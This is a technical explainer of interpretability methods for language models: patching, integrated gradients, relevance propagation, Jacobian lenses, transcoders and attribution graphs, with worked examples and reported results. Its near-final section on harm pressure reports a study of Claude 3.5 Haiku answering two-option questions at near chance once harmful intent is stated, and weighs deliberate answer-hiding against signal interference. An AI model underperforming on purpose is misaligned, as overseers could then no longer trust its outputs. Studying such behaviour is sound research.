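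The choice of what to rank can matter more than the choice of gradient. On Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues report that attribution patching had an average CMD of 0.08 for connections and 0.45 for whole components, where lower is better. Integrated gradients reduced the CMD for whole components only to 0.41. RelP, a one-pass method based on relevance propagation, also achieved 0.08.

Exact measurements did not always score highest either. Activation patching of each connection had a CPR of 2.30 on the name task in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for IG-inputs, but it did worse on both tasks reported for Qwen 2.5. Activation patching measures the effect of one connection with the rest of the model intact, while the benchmark patches most of the model at once. Integrated gradients has a similar weakness. As *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out, patching the excluded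 connections takes the model away from the line along which the method averaged its slopes.

Later entries combined or filtered gradient scores. In the 2025 shared task, one team averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and a method that learns which connections to remove, which raised the CPR on GPT-2's name task to 2.43. Another team recalculated the scores on resampled training data and discarded connections whose scores kept changing sign. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it scored 0.45, worse than plain EAP's 0.09.

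By September 2026, the method in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) was at the top of the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a score for each component by gradient descent. At each step, it picks a circuit size at random, partly replaces the activations of lower-scoring components, and adjusts the scores to preserve the right answer. After a single step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are equivalent to a form of integrated gradients. Further training makes the scores reflect how components behave when many others change too.

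A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1. Higher scores require circuits that favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does, for instance because they leave out components that lower that answer's logit. A CPR of 5.6 therefore does not mean that the circuits explain the models nearly three times as well as the runner-up's. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that most of the new method's lead on CPR came from this overshoot. Their own method, in a single untuned run, did better on CMD and worse on CPR.

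Arora, Acharya and colleagues recognise the problem and add that CPR gives too much weight to large circuits. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25, because a circuit that includes everything must match the model. They also measured how often small circuits score the right answer above the wrong one, which removes the reward for overshoot. On this measure, their method either beat integrated gradients or came close behind it, depending on which units it ranked.

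Faithfulness scores can also rank a worse circuit above a better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same method. On one group of tasks, a faithfulness score based on output probabilities ranked the worse circuit higher in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the method.

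## Replacing the later layers with a single matrix

The slope of an activation predicts how the output would change, but researchers often want to break down the output the network actually produced. For a single input, we can do this with only matrix multiplication if we freeze every nonlinear step in the state it had on that input.

In the small network with a = 2 and b = 1, the gates of p, q and r are open and the gate of s is closed. If we hold all four in those states, the output becomes

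y = 2p + q − 1 = 2(a − b) + (3b − a) − 1 = a + b − 1

One row of weights and a constant now replace both hidden layers. The output of 2 is the sum of 2 from a, 1 from b and −1 from the constant. The same method works starting from a hidden layer, where p contributes 2 and q contributes 1.

Yet the removal effect of a, with 0 as the replacement value, is still zero. The discrepancy comes entirely from p's gate. When a is 0, the sum for p is −1. The frozen network passes the −1 on and outputs 0, while the real network's ReLU turns it into 0 and the output stays at 2. Both answers are correct, because the contribution describes the sum the network computed when a was 2, and the removal effect describes what it would compute if a were 0.

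### An exact matrix for one prompt

In a ReLU network, the frozen coefficients are the slopes at that input. This isn't true of smooth functions such as Swish (also called SiLU), which multiplies a sum z by the fraction 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 1 the fraction is 0.73, so the output is 0.73, but multiplying z by the slope, 0.93, gives too large a result. The error is worse for normalisation, because doubling every number in the stream leaves the normalised stream unchanged, so if we multiply each number by its slope, the products add up to zero. Treating Swish's fraction and the normalisation's divisor as constants gives the right total in both cases.

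Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze whole language models in this way. In Llama 3 models, he held constant the normalisation divisors, the attention fractions and, in each SwiGLU neuron, the entire value of swish(g). The rest of the model is then linear, and its final vector, the one that the unembedding matrix converts into logits, is

output = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + J_k x_k

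where each x is the embedding of one token in the prompt and each J is a matrix. In Llama 3.2 3B, every J has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. There is no leftover constant like the −1 above because these models have no biases.

A Jacobian is the matrix of all slopes from one layer's activations to a later layer's. Golden calls his version the detached Jacobian, after the software command that makes a backward pass treat a value as a constant. The command doesn't change the forward pass, so the model's prediction stays the same.

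Golden tested the method on six model families, up to a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The matrices reproduced the output vector with a relative error of about one part in a million in 32-bit arithmetic and about one in a thousand in 16-bit, whereas the ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce it.

The matrices also had very low rank, meaning that a few directions accounted for most of their effect. For example, Llama 3.2 3B completed "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most". The strongest output directions corresponded to candidates for the next word, such as "most" and "one". The strongest input directions corresponded to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some tokens with no clear connection to the prompt.

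The match is exact only at the input for which Golden computed the matrices. A ReLU network keeps the same matrix throughout a linear region, but a transformer's smooth gates, attention fractions and divisors change whenever the input does, so each new prompt needs new matrices.

The tiny error also doesn't prove that the matrices assign credit correctly, since infinitely many matrices turn one given vector into another. The detached Jacobian is more informative than an arbitrary matrix because it comes from the model's own weights, but it still depends on what Golden chose to freeze. For example, suppose a SwiGLU neuron has g = 3 and u = 2, so its activation is about 5.7. If one earlier activation supplied all of g and another supplied all of u, freezing swish(g) would assign the whole 5.7 to the source of u and nothing to the source of g.

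### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Researchers who study image classifiers had faced the same choices for a decade. One of their methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), dates from 2015. It treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and works backward, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to how much each input contributed to the unit's sum.

In the small network, r receives all of the relevance, which is 2. The sum at r is made up of 2 from p, 1 from q and −1 from the bias, so p receives a relevance of 2 and q receives 1. The activation of p is made up of 2 from a and −1 from b, so its relevance of 2 splits into 4 for a and −2 for b. The activation of q is made up of 3 from b and −2 from a, so its relevance of 1 splits into 3 for b and −2 for a. In total, a receives 2 and b receives 1, the same as their contributions in the frozen network.

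This way of sharing relevance in a linear layer is called the 0-rule. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) also lists an ε-rule, which suppresses noise, and a γ-rule, which gives positive contributions more weight than negative ones. In its most extreme form, the γ-rule leaves out negative contributions, so r's relevance of 2 splits into 4/3 for p and 2/3 for q. All of p's share goes to a, and all of q's goes to b. The contribution of a falls from 2 to 4/3, although the network, the input and the output are the same.

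For the nonlinear parts of a transformer, the usual rules are:

| Step | Calculation | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | number ÷ divisor | freeze the divisor |
| Swish (SiLU) | z × 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | freeze the fraction 1/(1 + e^(−z)) |
| Attention | sum of fraction × value | freeze the attention fractions |
| Product in a gated MLP | swish(g) × u | halve the slope through each factor |

The last one, the half rule, prevents double counting. After the swish rule, a SwiGLU neuron still multiplies two signals that both depend on the stream:

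n = c × g × u

where c is the frozen fraction. With g = 3 and u = 2, c is about 0.95 and n is about 5.7. The slope for g times g is 5.7, and so is the slope for u times u, which makes 11.4 altogether. Arora and colleagues prove that without a correction, credit doubles each time it passes through a gated MLP, so a route through ten of them would receive 1,024 times too much. Halving both slopes gives 2.86 to each factor, and the total is right again.

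Conservation doesn't require an equal split. Giving 30 per cent to g and 70 per cent to u would also add up to 5.7, as would giving everything to u, which is Golden's choice. No measurement of the network can confirm the even split, though it seems natural because g and u play the same role in the frozen product.

Freezing attention is a bigger decision because it assigns all the credit to the values a head copies and none to the queries and keys that determined where it attended. For example, the heads that steer GPT-2's name movers away from the repeated name do so through queries, so they would receive no credit. Freezing the divisor similarly hides the effect of the entropy neurons.

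### Relevance patching

Besides producing contributions, these rules can help predict removal effects. Relevance patching, or RelP, works like attribution patching but replaces the slope with the coefficient from LRP. It needs the same two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of name-completion prompts, in eight models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. RelP's estimates correlated better with the measured effects, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The largest reported gap was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching.

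The LRP rules divide up credit, but they also predict the result of an intervention well. One likely reason is that a frozen coefficient describes a large change better than the local slope does. For swish, the frozen fraction equals the average slope between 0 and the neuron's input z, so it gives the exact change in the neuron's output when z drops to 0. The LRP rules also leave out some of the terms that make ordinary gradients noisy in deep networks.

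RelP doesn't help when gates open or close. For a ReLU, the frozen gate equals the slope, so in the small network RelP has the same error as attribution patching when a changes from 2 to 0.

The improvement was also smaller for attention outputs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that attention may need better rules, which would make sense given how much the current rule leaves out. Researchers also have to choose suitable rules for each architecture, whereas ordinary gradients work on any model unchanged.

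In a separate test on subject-verb agreement in Pythia 70M, the circuits found with RelP were about as faithful as those found using integrated gradients with ten steps. Arora and colleagues developed RelP independently and used it to trace circuits made up of individual neurons.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A matrix calculated for one prompt explains only that prompt, so to learn what an activation usually does, researchers need one that works across many prompts. The simplest candidate is the identity matrix, which needs no calculation and treats the later layers as if they did nothing. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes this approach. It multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer directly by the unembedding matrix to produce a ranking of tokens. Comparing the rankings from different layers often shows a prediction taking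 shape.

The logit lens relies on the direct route through the stream, so it works well in late layers but less well in early ones, which have many layers after them. The tuned lens is meant to correct this by training a matrix and a bias for each layer to predict the model's final output. It predicts that output well but tends not to show the intermediate steps.

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer ℓ, they computed

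J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the stream at the end of the model at the same or a later position t′. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. The result is one square matrix per layer, which stands in for all the later layers:

lens(h) = softmax(U × norm(J_ℓ h))

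where U is the unembedding matrix. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

The output is a ranked list of tokens that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. Each token also has a lens vector, a direction in the stream that promotes it. Multiplying a single neuron's output vector by J_ℓ and then by U estimates the neuron's typical effect on every logit. Unlike a virtual weight, this estimate includes effects that pass through later layers.

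In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens often shows intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" at the middle layers. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in Claude Opus 4.5, the lens ranked 21 first, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The J-lens found the steps most reliably on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, but the researchers see this as an advantage because the lens is meant to reveal the steps before the answer.

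### Testing whether the model uses the directions

A readable list doesn't prove that the model uses the directions behind it. To test whether it does, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the concepts "spider" and "ant" in the stream. They measured how much of the activation lay along each word's lens vector, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

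On 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate fact, such swaps made the new answer the model's top choice in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used "spider" before it computed the number of legs. This makes it less likely that the swaps worked because the "spider" vector already contained some of the answer, 8.

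The same swap can also affect different calculations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling the strength raised that to 101. Swaps between countries worked best, and swaps between number words worked poorly. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present along their lens vectors before the swap.

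The lens vectors account for only a small part of the activations but a large part of their effect on these questions. For 90 prompts, the researchers estimated each intermediate concept's direction without using the lens, then split it into a part made up of at most 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part explained only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. The remainder's success rate fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, so most of its effect must have passed through the lens directions in later layers.

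In an ablation test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at every token across a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. The strongest version of the test reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step almost to zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a passage barely changed.

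Other experiments showed that a model can use information without relying on its lens directions. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another task, the model wrapped lines of text at about the right width while the lens showed no numbers. A concept's absence from the lens is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't using it.

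### Noisy early layers

In roughly the first third of the model, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell whether these layers lack concepts that the model could put into words or whether the lens misses them. The second explanation is plausible because slopes from early layers pass through the most gates, products and divisors, so errors have more places to build up.

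*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* tests a fix for the J-lens, called the R-lens, which uses the same average but applies three LRP rules in the backward pass. It freezes the normalisation divisors and the swish fractions, and halves the slopes through gated products, but it does not freeze attention. The documentation for one public set of lenses, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, notes that the forward pass is identical for the two methods, so any difference comes from the backward pass.

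The R-lens often found concepts at much earlier layers than the J-lens. In "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", it gave "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens did so at layer 14. At the misspelling "aganst", it ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never showed the word at that token. The R-lens did no better than the J-lens on the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size and was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion parameters).

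On 30 questions with an intermediate step, ablating the R-lens direction for that step reduced accuracy more than ablating the J-lens or logit lens direction in nearly all models. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the ablation covered only the first half of the layers.

The post concludes that early layers clearly contain concepts that a lens can translate into words. The ablations support the claim that these directions matter. But the lens matrix includes the average effect of all the later layers, so it measures what an activation tends to lead to, which may differ from what the activation already represents. The lens may show "Japan" at layer 2 because later layers usually turn "sushi" into "Japan", even if layer 2 doesn't yet represent the country.

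The J-lens may also work less well on small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. Fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference. This result is not decisive, because the J-lens is also the weakest predictor of the next token in Anthropic's models. But it also did worse on a second test, where its theory suggests it should do better. Too little data is probably not the whole explanation, because Gurnee and colleagues found that on Sonnet 4.5 the J-lens outperformed both other lenses with as few as 10 prompts.

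In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described another version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. They found that some token positions have very noisy slopes, which corrupt an average that counts every position equally. The J++ lens still uses one matrix per layer, but it builds that matrix by sorting the layer's activations into clusters, computing a Jacobian for each cluster and combining the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mainly serve to discard clusters that give poor readouts. The method also uses the R-lens rules and filters out spurious tokens.

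Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or R-lens, but they call the work preliminary and their note gives no figures. Their changes make the matrix harder to interpret as a measurement. The J-lens is the average effect of a small change across a sample of text. The J++ lens gives more weight to some kinds of activation because they produce better readouts, so it no longer describes that average.

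### What averaging hides

The average slope over many inputs may not equal the slope at any of them. In the small network with b = 1, for example, the slope for a is −1, 1, 13 or 6, depending on the value of a. If a is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4, the average slope is 3.75.

Opposite effects can also cancel. Suppose a direction in the stream raises the logit for "Paris" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the lens would show no effect on "Paris", even though the direction changes that logit in every context. SwiGLU neurons make such reversals possible.

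The standard J-lens also averages together an activation's effects on what attention heads copy and on which positions they attend to. Gurnee and colleagues tried a version that holds the attention fractions fixed, so it measures only the effect on what heads copy. Ablating the directions it found could have larger effects, but the results were broadly similar. Attribution graphs, which trace separate connections on a single prompt, also hold attention fixed.

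The lens can list only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how the listed concepts relate to each other. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear, the list doesn't show whether the model used "spider" to find "eight" or reached both separately. The swap experiments can distinguish these two cases, but only by intervening on a particular prompt.

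Golden says the J-lens finds the variables in a calculation, while the exact Jacobian for one input can show the algorithm that connects them to produce a particular result. This fairly describes what the lens leaves out, but the detached Jacobian doesn't fully supply it either. Like a backward pass, it merges all the routes from a token to the output, which hides the intermediate steps.

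## Attribution graphs built from learned features

To trace the intermediate steps of a calculation, researchers need units between the input and the output that they can follow. Neurons are hard to use for this because many of them seem to respond to several unrelated things, and a single concept may involve many neurons. Researchers can instead train a second network to do the same job as the model's MLP layers, using units that are easier to understand, called features. An attribution graph is a diagram of how these learned features affect each other and the output on one prompt.

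### Transcoders

The best-known tool for extracting features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It describes the activations at one place in the model but not how the model computes the activations at the next. To learn how a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it, a researcher still has to trace the effect through all the neurons in between, whose gates depend on the input.

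Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a network to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Their transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
prediction = W_dec z + b_dec

where x is the input to the MLP layer and z holds the activations of the transcoder's features. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. This is the same design as an ordinary MLP layer, except that it has many more units and training keeps most of them at zero. The training loss is

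loss = ‖MLP(x) − prediction‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises activity. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

Leaving normalisation aside, the direct contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer, at the same token, is

contribution = activation of i × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j)

The dot product is a virtual weight, like those between neurons, and it is the same on every input.

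Transcoders seem to be about as readable as autoencoders. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random features of each kind from Pythia 410M without knowing which kind each one was, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features. In three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders matched or beat autoencoders at predicting accurately with few active features, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

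The researchers also tested whether a feature's connections alone reveal what it does. They picked random features in GPT-2 Small and traced their inputs without reading the text that activated them. One feature received input from features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations, then confirmed this by reading the text that activated it, which included examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

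### Writing to every later layer

When each layer has its own transcoder, similar features tend to appear in many layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, and found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. One possible reason for this repetition is that the residual stream vector grows longer from layer to layer in many models, so a layer has to amplify older information to keep newer information from outweighing it.

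Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)
ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the activations of the features that read from it, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. JumpReLU gives zero for any sum below a learned threshold and leaves larger sums unchanged. Training minimises the total of two losses:

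reconstruction loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²
sparsity loss = λ Σ tanh(c × ‖d_i‖ × a_i)

In the first expression, y_ℓ is the real MLP output. The second sums over all features in all layers, and d_i is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end. The tanh function rises steeply, then levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. Each active feature therefore adds a roughly fixed amount.

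The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. The largest for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active on average, and an error of about 11.5 per cent. Training these transcoders takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

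### A replacement model for one prompt

If a cross-layer transcoder imitated the MLP layers perfectly, it could replace them without changing the model's output. When the version with 10 million features replaced the MLP layers in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same 50 per cent of the time. The test left out the easiest tokens by using only those that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, the replacement is too inaccurate to be used to explain a particular answer, partly because errors in each layer carry over to the next.

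Ameisen and colleagues correct for these errors by building a local replacement model, which applies to one prompt only:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention fractions, normalisation divisors and MLP outputs.
2. Replace the neurons in every MLP layer with the transcoder's features.
3. At each layer and token, add the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction, as a constant error term.
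4. Hold the attention fractions and the divisors at their saved values.

The local replacement model reproduces every logit exactly. This isn't evidence that its features are right, because the error terms would guarantee the match even if the features were useless. But the features now affect each other only through multiplication and addition, and the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds.

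### Edges, influence and pruning

An attribution graph has a node for each active feature, each input token, each error term and each likely output token. The edge from a source s to a target feature or logit t is

edge from s to t = a_s × w_(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w_(s→t) is the virtual weight between them in the local replacement model. This virtual weight covers all the linear routes from s to t, including those that pass through attention heads to another token. One backward pass from t, with the nonlinear steps frozen, gives all the edges into it. These edges add up to the total that t compares with its threshold, so they have the property of conservation.

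An edge covers only a direct effect. To measure indirect effects too, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. These numbers form a matrix A. The entries of A² cover routes with two edges, those of A³ cover routes with three, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

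For example, suppose a graph has one input token, "Dallas", one error term, and two features, which we will call "Texas" and "say Austin". After scaling, the inputs to each node are:

| Node | Share from each input |
|---|---|
| "Texas" | "Dallas" 0.75, error 0.25 |
| "say Austin" | "Texas" 0.8, "Dallas" 0.2 |
| logit for "Austin" | "say Austin" 0.75, "Dallas" 0.25 |

The influence of "Texas" on the logit is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. "Dallas" influences the logit through three routes, which add up to 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.85. The error term has the remaining 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts from the input tokens rather than errors, here 0.85. A second score, completeness, gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than errors. A higher completeness score is better, unlike the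 circuit completeness score described earlier.

Because A contains absolute values, positive and negative routes add up instead of cancelling. A feature can therefore have a large influence score even if removing it would leave the output unchanged.

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by keeping the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.70, while a looser setting kept 236 nodes and gave 0.87.

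Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers manually group features with similar roles into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering them automatically but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a pipeline that typically selects 200 to 700 features from 600 to 5,000 before grouping them. To test whether a group's meaning matters, the paper compares interventions on the group with interventions on the same number of random features from the same layers.

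### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

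In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which activated features that promote the word "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals in general, and these also activated the "Austin" features. A shortcut from Dallas bypassed Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal activations. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

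They then replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model's choice of capital depended on its representation of the state. Researchers have since traced how a model answers the same question using its neurons instead of learned features.

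These tests are only partly independent of the graph. The researchers apply each change across a range of layers and fix the MLP outputs in that range, which guarantees that the direct effects within it match the graph. The graph is therefore tested by the effects on later features and on the model's answer, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the answer. The need for negative multiples also suggests that the features are incomplete. If the Texas features were the model's whole representation of Texas, setting them to zero should be enough. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism.

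Graphs can also show several partial calculations running in parallel. When Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features computed that the answer ends in 5, while others estimated its size. Suppressing the features for the final 6 of 36 made the model answer 98, which has the correct tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. But suppressing the features for the final 9 of 59 gave 91, even though 6 + 6 ends in 2, so the match between 98 and 9 + 9 may be partly a coincidence.

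### How well the graphs predict the model's behaviour

Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs from cross-layer and per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features for the 18-layer model:

| | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average route length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Cross-layer transcoders gave much shorter routes and a higher replacement score, but almost the same completeness. One reason may be that the replacement score falls at each step where an error enters, which favors shorter routes.

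These scores describe the replacement model. To test whether the graphs also describe the original model, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. The rank correlation between the graphs' influence scores and the measured effects was 0.72. Part of this agreement is probably built in, for the reason given above. The researchers also held the original model's attention fractions fixed, so the test couldn't detect effects caused by changes in where a head attends.

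In a harder test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model and compared the effects on all the activations. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The agreement fell with each further layer, and the size of the response became inaccurate faster than its direction. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct activations more accurately, did slightly worse on this test. Freezing the normalisation divisors may explain some of the error in size, since it removes a mechanism that limits the growth of activations.

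An attribution graph shows a feature's effects over the next few layers more reliably than its final effect on the output, so Ameisen and colleagues treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses.

### Explaining where attention goes

Freezing attention keeps the graph linear, but on some prompts it removes the part of the calculation that a researcher most wants to understand. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph links the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model selected option B.

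Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover these cases. A head's attention score comes from a query and a key. If the stream at each of the two tokens is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_i · W_QK v_j) + terms for biases and errors

The terms a_i and v_i are the activation and direction of feature i at the current token (the query side), b_j and v_j are those of feature j at the other token (the key side), and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. For example, if a_i is 2, b_j is 3 and the bracket is 0.5, this pair of features adds 3 to the score. Kamath and colleagues call each pair's contribution a QK attribution. With 100 active features on each side there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers rank the contributions by size and examine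 the largest.

A researcher also needs to know which attention heads carried an edge. This is difficult with transcoders, because the number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoided the problem by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that no edge spans more than one layer. But effects through MLP layers are then no longer linear, and keeping them linear was the main reason for using transcoders.

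In the "Sally" example, the important heads responded when features for names of aunts and uncles were active at both tokens. Suppressing these features on the key side, in about 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, made the model guess other typical names for aunts. When the researchers froze the attention of all the other heads, suppressing the features in fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. This suggests that other heads normally compensate, as in the self-repair experiments.

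On a multiple-choice question, attention heads attended to tokens where a "correct answer" feature was active. Moving this feature to a wrong option changed the model's choice. The graph didn't fully explain how the model computed the "correct answer" feature, because error terms hid some of its inputs.

Kamath and colleagues also found an unexpected mechanism when they asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended from the colour back to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they clashed. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on only the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

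QK attributions explain a head's attention score for a position, but not the final fraction of attention that position receives, which also depends on the scores of all the other positions. To find out why a head ignored one position, a researcher still has to inspect the competing scores by hand.

Other groups are working on the same problem. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses a different method to divide attention scores among features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, now offers graphs from the research group OpenMOSS that include attention.

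### Wrong answers under harm pressure

In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used QK attributions to explain a drop in Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy. The model answered all 129 of their two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when they added a statement that the user planned to do something harmful with the answer.

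With the statement present, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93 per cent of cases, which suggests that the statement usually didn't change which answer the model represented as true. The heads that usually select the answer often attended to the wrong option, so the mistake often arose there rather than in a later layer that reversed their choice.

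The researchers traced the change to one feature, which is normally active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. On the query side of the answer-selecting heads, this feature interacted negatively with key-side features for harmful phrases, which lowered the attention scores. It barely interacted with the "correct answer" features. Suppressing the feature brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. Suppressing it only on the query side of some middle-layer heads gave the same result, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention.

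With two options, an accuracy of 48.1 per cent is close to guessing, but a model that deliberately hid the right answer would choose the wrong one nearly every time. The result fits better with interference between two signals, and Goel, Gurnee and colleagues also describe it that way.

The explanation is incomplete. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answers, although activating it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent. The researchers suggest that the model may spread its assessment of harm over several features and layers. They also found that error terms interacted with the refusal feature in ways they could not explain.

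### Error terms and inactive features

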